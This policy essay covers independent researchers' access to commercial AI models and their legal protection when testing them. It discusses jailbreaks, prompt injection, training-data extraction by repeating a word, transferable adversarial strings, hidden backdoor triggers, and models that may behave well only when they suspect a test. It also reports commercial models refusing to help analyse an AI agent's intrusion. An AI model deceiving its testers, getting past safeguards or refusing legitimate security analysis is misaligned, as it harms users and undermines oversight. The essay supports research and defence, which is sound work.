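Open models are useful for trying out a method, but a study of an open model can't show whether a commercial chatbot has the same fault. Researchers would have to test the commercial model, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced gives them no more right to do so than any customer has.

The text the U.S. House of Representatives received in July gives only auditors and officials access to unpublished material. Independent researchers could not get an IVO's evidence from the government either, because section 5 exempts that evidence from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records.

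The Under Secretary probably couldn't fix this by regulation. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, describes the power to make rules as "narrow", and none of the regulations in the bill concerns researchers. The closest one sets the minimum contents of frameworks, which must cover how a developer uses third parties to assess risk. An ambitious Under Secretary could ask each company to explain how it works with outsiders it doesn't pay, but a company could truthfully answer that it doesn't work with any.

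The November changes on near misses and government-assigned evaluators would not give a university team access to a company either, though the full revised text could include a provision for researchers.

The July bill would also have kept states from filling part of the gap. It would have preempted state rules on outside evaluation of catastrophic risk, including any requirement that a developer "provide access to an AI model, model weights, training data" or similar material for that purpose. States could still have protected minors from harms such as content promoting self-harm, so a state might have been able to require access for a study of teenagers and chatbots, but not for a study of biological weapons. The November version would leave stronger state laws in place.

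The July bill's definition of deployment helps researchers a little, because a developer could lend a university a model for evaluation without having to produce a transparency report. The exception depends on the "primary purpose" of the loan. If the university let its whole campus use the model for coursework, the loan might count as deployment.

### Which questions need which access

Most researchers don't need a model's weights, and a law that treated every request as a request for weights would give companies an easy reason to refuse. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three parts of access that people often lump together: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how much time they get.

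Charnock and colleagues place gray-box access between black-box and white-box access. It gives the evaluator a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability the model gave to each word of an answer, or lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). They had in mind evaluators who work with a company, but their categories also suit independent researchers.

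| Research question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Does the model give worse medical advice in Spanish than in English? | Black-box queries to a version that doesn't change |
| How much do the safety filters reduce dangerous answers? | Black-box queries with the filters on and off |
| Does the model behave well only because it suspects a test? | Its raw written reasoning, and ideally its internal activity |
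| Could a customer remove the safeguards through further training? | Gray-box access, with fine-tuning |
| Does the model contain a hidden backdoor? | White-box access |
| How often do real users get harmful answers? | Usage logs |

Anyone can buy the queries needed to compare a model's error rates in Spanish and English, but an update between the tests makes the results hard to interpret. For example, a team might run its English questions in March and its Spanish ones in April, and find error rates of 9 and 14 percent respectively. If the company updated the model on 1 April, the team can't tell how much of the gap comes from the language. No one else can repeat the test once the company withdraws the old version.

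Requiring companies to keep each released version available to registered researchers for, say, two years would fix both problems. Companies would have to keep some hardware ready for old models, but they would reveal nothing they had not already sold to the public. They would also need to relax their limits on queries per customer, which can leave a sample too small to support a conclusion.

Gray-box access makes rare behavior much easier to study. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a team would need about 30,000 queries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If the team can see the probability of each word, it can calculate the chance of that exact answer in a single run by multiplying the probabilities of its words. This method works only for wordings the team has thought of, so researchers would still need to sample to find others.

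Some questions about a model are almost impossible to answer with queries alone. Someone might plant a backdoor that makes a model misbehave whenever it sees a secret five-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^20 possible phrases, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about three million years to try them all. White-box access lets a researcher see how the model's internal activity responds to different inputs and use that to guide the search, though it doesn't guarantee finding the phrase. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the general case for white-box access and adds that auditors also need documents and data about how the company built the model.

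Deeper access carries risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can use output probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and that a malicious evaluator could get help with a cyberattack from a version of the model that never refuses requests. Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and having researchers work through a special interface. Bucknall and Trager proposed such an interface in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), which examined what access different types of research require.

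Researchers with access to a model often lack time more than anything else. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week before release, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent teams need lasting access more than early access, because a university's ethics review alone can take longer than a week.

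Charnock and colleagues combine their categories into three access levels and suggest using the higher levels when a new model is much more capable than the last. For independent researchers, the research question would be a better guide. Looking for backdoors requires white-box access even if the model is not very capable, while a researcher comparing a model's behavior across languages needs only black-box access to any model. A federal law could give stable black-box access to anyone who registers and require an application for deeper access.

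Usage logs, which record what people asked and how the model replied, need separate rules because sharing them exposes users at least as much as companies.

### Europe's vetted-researcher scheme

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to nonpublic data from very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. The law dates from 2022, but this route opened only on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. An application has five steps:

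1. The researchers show that they qualify. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must also need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU or a company's measures against one.
2. A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, decides. The final word belongs to the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base, which for many American companies is Ireland. Researchers may apply through their own country's coordinator, which gives a first opinion. The deciding coordinator has 80 working days.
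3. The company may ask for changes within 15 days, on two grounds only. Either it doesn't have the data, or access would cause significant weaknesses in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator rules on the request within another 15 days.
4. The coordinator sets the terms of access. Depending on how sensitive the data are, the company may send them to the researchers or keep them in a secure environment where the researchers can work on them.
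5. The researchers publish their results free of charge within a reasonable time, while protecting users' personal data. The regulator posts an overview of the approved request, so other scientists can see who is studying what.

The list of systemic risks is much broader than catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act and includes harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The rule on objections is the part most worth copying, because a company can't simply refuse a request and has to suggest another way to answer the question. Eligibility is narrower, since a journalist without a post at a research organization can't apply for nonpublic data, however good the project.

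The scheme is also slow. If everyone uses the full time allowed, researchers wait nearly five months for data, so an application filed on the first day could have waited until late March 2026. Published studies are therefore a poor measure of the scheme's first year.

Early enforcement concerned a simpler right in the same article, which gives researchers, including those at nonprofits, access to publicly visible platform data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, in part for obstructing researchers. The fine came more than two years after these duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, even though the right to public data was explicit.

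Chatbots could also come under the scheme. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. If the search feature were designated, however, it would be open to dispute whether researchers could request conversations that involved no search.

Senators from both parties introduced an American counterpart, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, in 2022 and again in 2023, but it has not become law. Under the bill, the National Science Foundation (NSF) would review research proposals, the FTC would set privacy and security conditions, and social media companies would have to supply the data for approved projects. The bill would probably not cover chatbots, because it defines platforms by the content their users share with one another.

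The NSF has more experience judging research than a communications regulator does, and a single national reviewer would avoid the EU's handoff between countries. But the NSF is exposed to politics. In April 2025 it canceled grants for research on misinformation, among other subjects, because they no longer matched its priorities. A scheme for AI would need fixed criteria, written reasons for every refusal and a right of appeal, or officials could approve only the studies they liked.

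### How a study of users in distress would work

Suppose Congress adopted such a scheme for AI developers, with the NSF judging the science, the FTC setting privacy rules and companies limited to the EU's two grounds for objecting. A university team wants to know how often a popular chatbot gives harmful replies to people who say they are suicidal, and whether the replies get worse in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. An IVO would have no reason to investigate, because deaths that happen one at a time don't count as a catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act.

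The team would start without special access, writing a few hundred conversations and sending them to the chatbot. This would reveal some of what can go wrong. But researchers pretending to be in crisis don't write the way people in crisis do, and invented conversations can't show how often the problem occurs. The version sold to programmers may also lack filters and warnings that the consumer app has. The team would therefore apply for logs of real conversations.

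Independent researchers would need a very large random sample of users to measure how often a chatbot gives harmful replies to people at risk of suicide. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 5 percent of those users got a harmful reply, researchers would need about 1,800 of them to measure the rate to within one percentage point. A random sample would have to cover about 1.2 million weekly users to include that many, and nearly all the others would have had unrelated conversations.

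The company could instead hand over 1,800 conversations that its own safety software had flagged. That would be far less intrusive, but it would leave out people whose distress the software missed, and they may have received the worst replies. If the software misses one case in five, a million unflagged users would include about 300 such people. To look for them, the team could run its own screening program inside the company's systems and read only the conversations the program selected. Reviewers would have to understand that searching a million people's chats by computer can be the more private option.

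Removing names would not make these records anonymous. A message that mentions a small town, a job at its only pharmacy and a brother's funeral last week identifies the writer to anyone who lives there. Asking users for permission would be more respectful, but many wouldn't answer, and reminding someone of a crisis could itself do harm. Federal rules on human research let an ethics board waive consent if the study poses minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver. The team would have to persuade its board on both points. The board would also want a plan for responding if a conversation suggested that someone was still in danger.

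US privacy law is poorly suited to this kind of study. The main health privacy law, HIPAA, generally doesn't cover what people tell a consumer chatbot, so the scheme would need its own penalties for misuse. The Stored Communications Act restricts when some providers may hand over the contents of messages, and a company could argue that it covers chatbot conversations. Congress should expressly authorize the disclosure. It should also give every approved project a certificate of confidentiality, which protects sensitive research records from subpoenas. Without one, a lawyer in a custody dispute might try to get a parent's chats from the university.

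The company might object that it no longer has conversations that users deleted. If so, the team can only note in its paper that they are missing. The company might also argue that sharing the scores its safety software assigns would help people evade the software. That is plausible, but the company could easily tell the team only whether the software flagged a conversation. The company may worry more about lawsuits, because parents have sued OpenAI over a teenager's suicide and a bad result would help plaintiffs like them. EU law doesn't let companies object because of embarrassment or liability, and a federal law shouldn't either.

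Once approved, the team would work in a secure environment and could take out only statistics, each based on at least, say, ten people. Someone other than the company should check that the data are complete. In 2021 Facebook apologized to researchers for giving them a dataset that left out about half of its US users. An auditor with access to the company's systems could make this check if the law added it to the auditor's duties.

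The company could check the draft paper for secrets and exploitable weaknesses within a fixed time, but could not veto publication. By then it might well have replaced the model that produced the conversations. Each conversation's record should include the model version, and the researchers should be able to replay the conversations on the newer model, still inside the secure environment. They could then report whether the problem remains, which users and regulators would most want to know.

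### Company programs and shared data

OpenAI and Anthropic already give some outside researchers free credits to use their models. The credits help cover the cost of large experiments, but they mostly pay for black-box queries. Each company also chooses who gets credits and can end its program.

Social media research shows how fragile access is when companies control it. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists had used for years to follow what spread on Facebook. A year earlier, Michael Wagner, the outside observer of a large project by Meta and academics on the 2020 election, had written in *Science* that the project's model was "independence by permission". He thought the studies were rigorous but objected that Meta had shaped which questions the researchers could ask.

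Researchers can also collect conversations without any company's help. To build the WildChat dataset, a team offered people free use of ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record and share their chats, and gathered about a million conversations. Other researchers could ask volunteers to download and donate their chat histories. Consent is much simpler in both cases, and the data are good enough to study what people ask for and how models respond in ordinary use. The data are less useful for studying distress, because people are less likely to confide in a chatbot when they know strangers will read the conversation, and those a chatbot has harmed most may be the least able to volunteer.

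### Public computing power

Access to a model is little use to a team that can't afford to run experiments on it. The main federal response to this problem is the National AI Research Resource, which the NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and contributions from technology companies. A federal task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the full version. A broad draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office covers the resource, as does the June discussion draft.

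The resource mainly helps people who study open models. It would pay for the chips a university needs to fine-tune one or search it for backdoors, but it gives researchers no right to access a company's model or logs. It also depends on donated computing power and credits, which is a problem because some of the donors are the companies that safety researchers want to examine, and public money would remove that dependence.

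It could do more if combined with an access law. Part of the pilot already provides secure computing for research on sensitive data. Congress could have developers place logs for approved studies there, so that the distress team wouldn't have to work on the company's machines, where the company could watch which records the team opened. Developers could also deposit model versions they had withdrawn from sale, so that researchers could rerun old experiments. They would resist handing over the weights of recent models, with some reason, because a facility holding several companies' weights would be an attractive target for thieves.

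### Small public copies of secret models

A law could give researchers a smaller version of a secret model instead of access to the model itself. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that any company releasing a frontier model should also have to release an "analog", a model with a similar architecture and between 0.5 and 5 percent as many parameters. The company would train the analog on the same data and then teach it to imitate the large model's outputs (distillation). It would publish the analog's weights under an open license within one to three months of the large model's launch, with a general description of the training data and enough documentation for others to reproduce the work.

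Access would then be broader than any vetted-researcher scheme could provide. Anyone could do white-box research without an application or confidentiality agreement, and a graduate student abroad would have the same access as a team at Stanford.

The proposal works only if findings from a small model also hold for a large one, and Upadhyay and colleagues cite two experiments in support. In the first, Oozeer, who also co-wrote the proposal, worked with colleagues to find an adjustment to the internal activity of a 0.5-billion-parameter model that almost switched off a backdoor in it. When they translated the adjustment for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the share of triggers that activated the backdoor fell from nearly 100 percent to under 5 percent. In the second, Lee and colleagues transferred similar adjustments from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.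 The transferred adjustments had much the same effects as adjustments made directly for the larger model.

The larger models in the experiments had at most eight times as many parameters as the smaller ones, whereas under the proposal a frontier model would have 20 to 200 times as many as its analog. The experimenters could also inspect the internals of both models, but an outsider who found a fix in an analog would have to ask the company to translate it for the frontier model and report whether it worked.

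An analog would also lack much of what people want to study. The ability to recognize a test may appear only in larger models. The team studying distress would learn little from a small model without the consumer app's filters or users. Analogs are therefore better for inventing methods, such as new ways to detect backdoors, than for measuring how a particular product behaves.

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, which looks too low. Their estimate includes 5,700 hours of chip time for the main training. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), so chips that sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second could process about 170 billion tokens in that time. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens. The requirement for identical data implies using that much text, which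 would take about 500,000 hours and cost some $6 million at the same hourly price. A large frontier developer could still afford this, since a company must have spent at least $1 billion in three years to count as one.

Companies would have stronger objections than cost. The proposal compares analogs to generic drugs, but generics generally arrive after a patent expires, whereas competitors would get a model distilled from the company's newest product within three months. Open weights might also help people work out which copyrighted works were in the training data, which would interest both researchers and plaintiffs. The company would have to run a security evaluation before release, but if the evaluation missed dangerous knowledge that the analog had inherited, no one could recall the weights.

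Upadhyay and colleagues suggest a year of voluntary releases, followed by a mandate that the government could enforce through the Export Control Reform Act. That law restricts technology transfers, so Congress would almost certainly have to write a new one to compel a release. The voluntary year is the better idea, particularly if developers used it to test whether findings on analogs hold for the large model. They could check 50 findings made by outsiders and publish how many held. If 40 did, the case for a mandate would be strong, but if only ten did, researchers would know not to rely on analogs.

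## Legal protection for researchers who test AI models

A researcher who wants to test a commercial chatbot can buy an account, but the company's terms may forbid the test. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would protect licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over the models they assess, but it offers independent researchers no similar protection.

If someone tests a public model without permission, the company could close their account or sue them for breach of its terms. It could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, or section 1201 of the copyright statute, which forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Prosecutors can also bring charges under either law.

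### Account bans and breach of contract

Losing the account is the mildest of these risks and by far the most common. Writing in support of a copyright exemption, Boucher, a trust and safety researcher who tests generative AI for bias and harmful content, said that one service had responded to such work with a ban. In January 2024 the film artist Reid Southen and the psychologist Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney had banned Southen after he showed that its image generator would reproduce frames from well-known films. That September, OpenAI emailed warnings to people who tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning. One went to Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's generative AI bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws.

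The risk of suspension also limits how large a study can be. Suppose a team needs to send 2,000 prompts about weapons to measure how often a model's filters fail, and each prompt has a 0.5 percent chance of triggering a suspension. On average, the team would send about 200 prompts before losing its account, and its chance of finishing would be less than 1 in 20,000. If the filters fail on 1 percent of prompts, a team that sends only 200 has a 13 percent chance of seeing no failures.

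Lawsuits for breach of terms are much rarer, but X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the nonprofit published research on hate speech on the platform. X accused the group of, among other things, collecting posts in breach of its terms. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and concluded that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. A company would also struggle to show much loss from a few thousand queries that a researcher had paid for.

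Even so, a small research group might not be able to afford the legal fees for a case it would win. University lawyers may also refuse to approve a project that clearly breaks a contract, so some studies never start.

### The hacking statute after *Van Buren*

The CFAA punishes people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. Prosecutors once argued that breaking a rule about how to use a computer was enough to violate it. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which involved a Georgia police sergeant who took money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Court held, 6–3, that people exceed authorized access only when they obtain information from areas of the computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases.

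A researcher with a paid account already has authorized access to the model. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, produces text the developer didn't want, but it doesn't retrieve files that are off-limits to the researcher. Jailbreaking therefore carries a low risk of liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Some risk remains because the Supreme Court left open whether a contract can restrict access under the CFAA or only a technical barrier can.

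The risk rises if the researcher returns after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found that a company violated the CFAA when it kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it by letter to stop. A banned researcher who opened a second account would be in a similar position. Tricking an AI agent into opening another customer's files is riskier still, because those files are clearly off limits.

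In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in a case between Amazon and Perplexity that when a user directs an AI agent to visit a site, the user is the one accessing it, according to disclose.io's bulletin *Policy Pulse* (2026). The court left Amazon's contract claims open. A researcher whose agent runs 10,000 tests overnight is probably responsible for all of them, including any that went beyond the plan.

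Criminal charges have been less likely since 2022, when the Justice Department adopted a policy that federal prosecutors should decline to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The department also said breaking a site's terms, for example by creating fictional accounts on a hiring website, would not by itself justify charges. This helps researchers who test résumé filters with invented applicants.

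The protection for good-faith research covers the search for security flaws, but a model that gives worse medical advice in Spanish doesn't have a security flaw in the usual sense. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, similarly said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

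The policy also creates no right that a defendant could enforce in court, and a later administration could withdraw it. It doesn't bind private companies, which can sue under the CFAA if they lose at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws. In 2021 Missouri's governor called for the prosecution of a reporter who had found teachers' Social Security numbers in the code of a state website. The local prosecutor declined to file charges about four months later.

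### The copyright statute and the 2024 decision

Section 1201 forbids getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, which can include software. Damages run from $200 to $2,500 per act. If a court counted every jailbreak prompt as an act of circumvention, a team that sent 4,000 of them could owe between $800,000 and $10 million.

Every three years the U.S. Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). For the 2024 round, it received a petition to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI systems, including research on biased, sexually explicit or infringing output. HackerOne, academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry coalition, supported the idea, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). So did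 the Justice Department's computer-crime section and the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult.

The Office denied the petition in October 2024 (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, agreed that trustworthiness research was important. But she found that the harm came from "third-party control of online platforms", not from section 1201, and suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to address it, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She was right about the cause, since a company can close an account without relying on copyright law, and an exemption would not have stopped Midjourney from banning Southen.

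The refusal also helped researchers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Copyright Office clarified that jailbreak prompts, prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads) and opening a new account do not by themselves violate section 1201. Courts don't have to agree, but a company that sued over a jailbreak under section 1201 would have to argue against the office that runs the exemption process.

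The existing exemption for good-faith security research does little to protect someone testing a chatbot. It covers research on a device the researcher lawfully acquired, or on someone else's computer with the owner's permission. Commercial models run on their developers' computers, so a researcher without the developer's permission isn't covered.

Taken together, these authorities suggest roughly the following risks:

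| What the researcher does | CFAA | Section 1201 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks questions that the terms forbid | Very low | Very low |
| Uses jailbreak prompts from a valid account | Low | Low |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Moderate | Low |
| Gets an agent to open another customer's files | High | Uncertain |
| Breaks encryption to copy a model's weights | Very high | High |

The next round of exemptions has begun, but it isn't clear whether the U.S. Copyright Office will consider one for AI research again. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office has sorted requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. That summary names only one of them, software repair. The first comments are due on 7 December 2026, opposing comments on 22 February 2027, and replies on 22 March. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption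 except the one for repairing medical devices, so the security research exemption should continue. AI research has no exemption to renew. If the Office granted one, it would probably take effect in October 2027 and last three years.

### A legal safe harbor and a technical one

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) and found that none fully protected outside research. They proposed a way to protect researchers from both lawsuits and bans. Several of the same researchers turned the study into advice for policymakers in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief that recommends two separate protections.

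A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue. It would cover claims under both the CFAA and section 1201, as long as the researcher acted in good faith and followed accepted practice for reporting flaws. A court or investigator would decide whether the researcher met these conditions only after the research was done, and only if someone challenged it.

A technical safe harbor is a company's promise not to suspend or slow down a researcher's account because of the research. The company has to keep this promise while the test is still running, when it may not know who is sending the prompts. The brief therefore suggests reviewing researchers in advance, or at least reviewing any suspension that looks unfair. It recommends outside reviewers because companies that choose their own researchers may favor friendly ones.

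A promise not to sue and protection against account suspension are each weak without the other. A company that only promises not to sue could still close a researcher's account on the first day, and one that only protects the account could still threaten legal action after the study is finished.

Both would cover tests for any type of response that the company's terms prohibit, except responses that would be illegal. That limit excludes some important work. A researcher who tests whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children may commit a crime if it does, and no company can waive criminal law. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorized testers do this work. Congress would need to write a similarly narrow permission, separate from any general safe harbor.

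Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, suggested two ways for Congress to act. The Defense Department already had orders to create a bug bounty for security flaws in the foundation models it was adopting. The memo's draft text would give the department 180 days to add "unsafe model behaviors" to the bounty and would require defense contracts to allow participation. This would use the government's position as a customer and wouldn't need a new regulator, but it would cover only models the department uses.

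They also recommended extending the safe harbor in section 9 of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, an unenacted bill on social media research, to AI platforms. The 2023 version of the bill would bar civil claims and criminal liability for collecting platform data as part of research or newsgathering. The researcher or journalist would have to aim to inform the public, take reasonable steps to protect users' privacy and avoid misleading them, and not place a material burden on the platform. Researchers wouldn't need a university post. The safe harbor is probably the best starting text for an AI clause, although its drafters had data collection in mind and it wouldn't prevent account bans.

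A voluntary approach may not be enough. According to the memo, several companies had indicated they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to.

### What companies promise now

Some companies made changes after seeing the 2024 study. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, academic work on model safety. Anthropic started a bounty for universal jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards on many dangerous questions. Most other protection covered only conventional security flaws, such as one that gives access to someone else's account. Meta also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, which makes its promise of protection hard to rely on.

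HackerOne tried to set a common standard in 2026. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company that adopts the text promises to:

- exempt good-faith AI research from terms of service that would interfere with it
- refrain from suing or reporting the researcher, even for bypassing technical measures
- help to make known that the research was in good faith if someone else sues

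The statement covers research on any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so it is much broader than the Justice Department's policy. But researchers must use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of the system or the people who use it. An age-biased résumé filter harms applicants, but its user is the employer, so a company could argue that the statement does not cover a study of that bias. Adding "or anyone it affects" to the condition would remove the doubt.

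The promise also applies only to research reported to the company while its program is active, and only to systems the company owns or controls. If a hospital adopts the statement for a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, the hospital can't promise that OpenAI won't sue the researcher or take action against their account. A researcher testing that chatbot would need a promise from both the hospital and OpenAI.

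Companies that adopt the statement can display a banner on their HackerOne profiles. Neither the statement nor CyberScoop's report on the launch names any company that has adopted it, so it is unclear how widely the largest developers have.

CyberScoop describes OpenAI and Anthropic as keeping tighter control of outside research. OpenAI vets the members of its testing network and decides how much work to give them, which can be as little as five to ten hours a year. Safety researchers can also apply to a separate OpenAI program. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers people who test its systems solely to find a reportable vulnerability, do no more than they need to prove it exists, and coordinate with the company before publishing. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to agree on the timing. These rules make sense for someone who finds a security flaw in a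 server, but they don't suit a study that compares a model's answers across 40 languages, because the researcher is measuring a rate and has no single vulnerability to report.

State AI laws don't protect these researchers either. In August 2026 disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten frontier AI measures from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. Four are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten makes a researcher liable for anything, but they also contain no safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act as introduced also lacks such a safe harbor.

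The review suggests that these laws might even make testing harder. A developer that must plan for catastrophic cyberattacks has another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, even from someone with permission to test the system. However, no statute requires developers to refuse these requests, disclose.io presents this effect as an inference, and the filters existed before the laws. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion by OpenAI's agent, commercial models refused to help with the analysis, so its staff had to use an open model on their own computers.

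### How to report a flaw

A safe harbor that depends on responsible reporting needs rules for what to report, to whom, and how long to wait. Software security has such rules, but flaws in AI models differ from software flaws in important ways.

In the best-known example, researchers found in 2023 that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a word forever, would eventually start reproducing its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published about 90 days later. ChatGPT then began to warn some users who tried the prompt that they might be violating its terms. Such a warning may protect people's data, but it also deters people from checking whether OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

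*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three changes to AI flaw reporting: a standard report form with rules of conduct for researchers, company disclosure programs that accept reports of more than security flaws, and a shared center that passes reports to everyone affected.

On the form, the researcher would identify the system and version, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policy it violates, and estimate the flaw's severity and frequency. The frequency estimate matters more for AI than for ordinary software because a model may behave differently each time. If a flaw appears in 3 percent of attempts, an engineer who tries the prompt 20 times has a 54 percent chance of never seeing it and might close the report. The engineer has a reason to keep trying if the researcher reports 30 failures in 1,000 attempts.

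Reports often need to go to several recipients because the same flaw can affect more than one model. In 2023 researchers led by Andy Zou generated strings of odd-looking text that bypassed the safety training of open models. Some of the same strings also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, so telling only one developer would have left the others exposed. A business that builds products on a model may need to know too, because it might be able to add a filter before the developer retrains the model. The coordination center would save the researcher from having to find these contacts, and could withhold details from a recipient that couldn't keep them secure.

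Google's Project Zero generally gives companies 90 days to fix a software flaw before it publishes the details, and the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and companies handle reports, normally allows 45. Deadlines for AI need room to be shorter or longer, because a developer may be able to block one jailbreak in a day but need months of training to reduce a bias across languages. As with audit findings, only exploitable flaws justify a long delay, so a reasonable federal default would be 90 days for those and a shorter period for the company to comment on everything else. The coordinator could grant one extension if a company showed that it was working on a fix.

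The existing channels for reporting security flaws would not be enough. According to *Policy Pulse*, the House passed a defense bill in July 2026 with a provision (section 1507) to help federal contractors receive reports about vulnerabilities in the government systems they operate, but the Senate version had no counterpart. The provision doesn't mention biased or unreliable answers. The same bulletin describes a pilot that lets Anthropic and OpenAI assign official tracking numbers to security flaws they find in widely used products. An outsider who finds that a model gives dangerous medical advice has no equivalent system.

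### Would bad actors claim to be researchers?

The main objection is that a safe harbor would protect people it shouldn't. Someone trying to get help with a biological weapon could send the same prompts as a safety researcher and, if caught, claim to be testing the model.

This objection is weak against the legal safe harbor, which would remove the company's claims only against people who meet the conditions and would not protect someone who planned an attack. Such a person is also unlikely to worry about a lawsuit over terms of service. In the Stanford brief, Klyman and colleagues add that researchers would have to justify their conduct afterward, so just saying they were doing research would not be enough.

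The objection is stronger against the technical safe harbor. A ban is one of the few ways a company can interrupt a dangerous user, and a review six weeks later could come too late. The company should therefore be able to suspend any account at once if it sees a serious danger. Researchers then need a quick and fair way to get their accounts back.

Reviewing suspensions afterward is practical only if few people ask for a review. Suppose a company suspends 50,000 accounts a month and 1 percent of their owners claim to be researchers. At two hours per case, the reviews would take 1,000 hours a month, or about six full-time staff. Many more owners would make the claim once they learned that it got them a review, and if half did, the company would need more than 300 staff.

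Advance registration would reduce false claims of research. Before starting, a researcher could file a short, dated plan stating the model, the type of prompts and the approximate number of prompts. The reviewer would then compare the plan with the account's activity. Someone who invented a research project after being caught would have no plan on file. The reviewer could also spot activity outside a registered plan, such as 300 questions about nerve agents under a plan to test medical advice.

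If researchers registered directly with the developer, the company would know which accounts were theirs and could give them a more careful version of the model, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to pollute less during emissions tests. An independent registry could instead hold the plans and reveal a researcher's identity only when a company suspended the account. The registry would have to accept researchers without an institutional affiliation. The disclose.io review found that "verified" access usually means institutional access, although independent researchers find many flaws.

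Attackers might still register under false names or steal a registered researcher's password. A technical safe harbor shouldn't require a company to turn off its filters, so a stolen account would face the same refusals as any other. For the most dangerous topics, the law could require a stricter identity check and let the company restrict testing to a secure environment.

The remaining danger is publication. In the 2024 memo, Klyman and colleagues go too far in saying that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks" on the grounds that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. A capable government might find a jailbreak without help, but many other people would use it only because someone had posted it. A condition on publishing can address most of this danger. A researcher who found a way to get weapons instructions could publish how often it worked and which models it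 affected, but give the exact prompts only to the developers and the coordinator until the flaw was fixed.

### What a federal clause would need

The revised FRONTIER Act or a later bill could include a research safe harbor without changing its rules for developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbors for good-faith research and auditing that depend on following established practice and don't leave a gap in liability. To meet that standard, and to work for someone who studies bias as well as someone who studies weapons, a clause would need:

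1. **Open eligibility.** It should protect journalists and independent researchers as well as universities.
2. **A wide subject.** It should cover reliability, fairness, privacy and explainability as well as security, and harm to people who aren't users.
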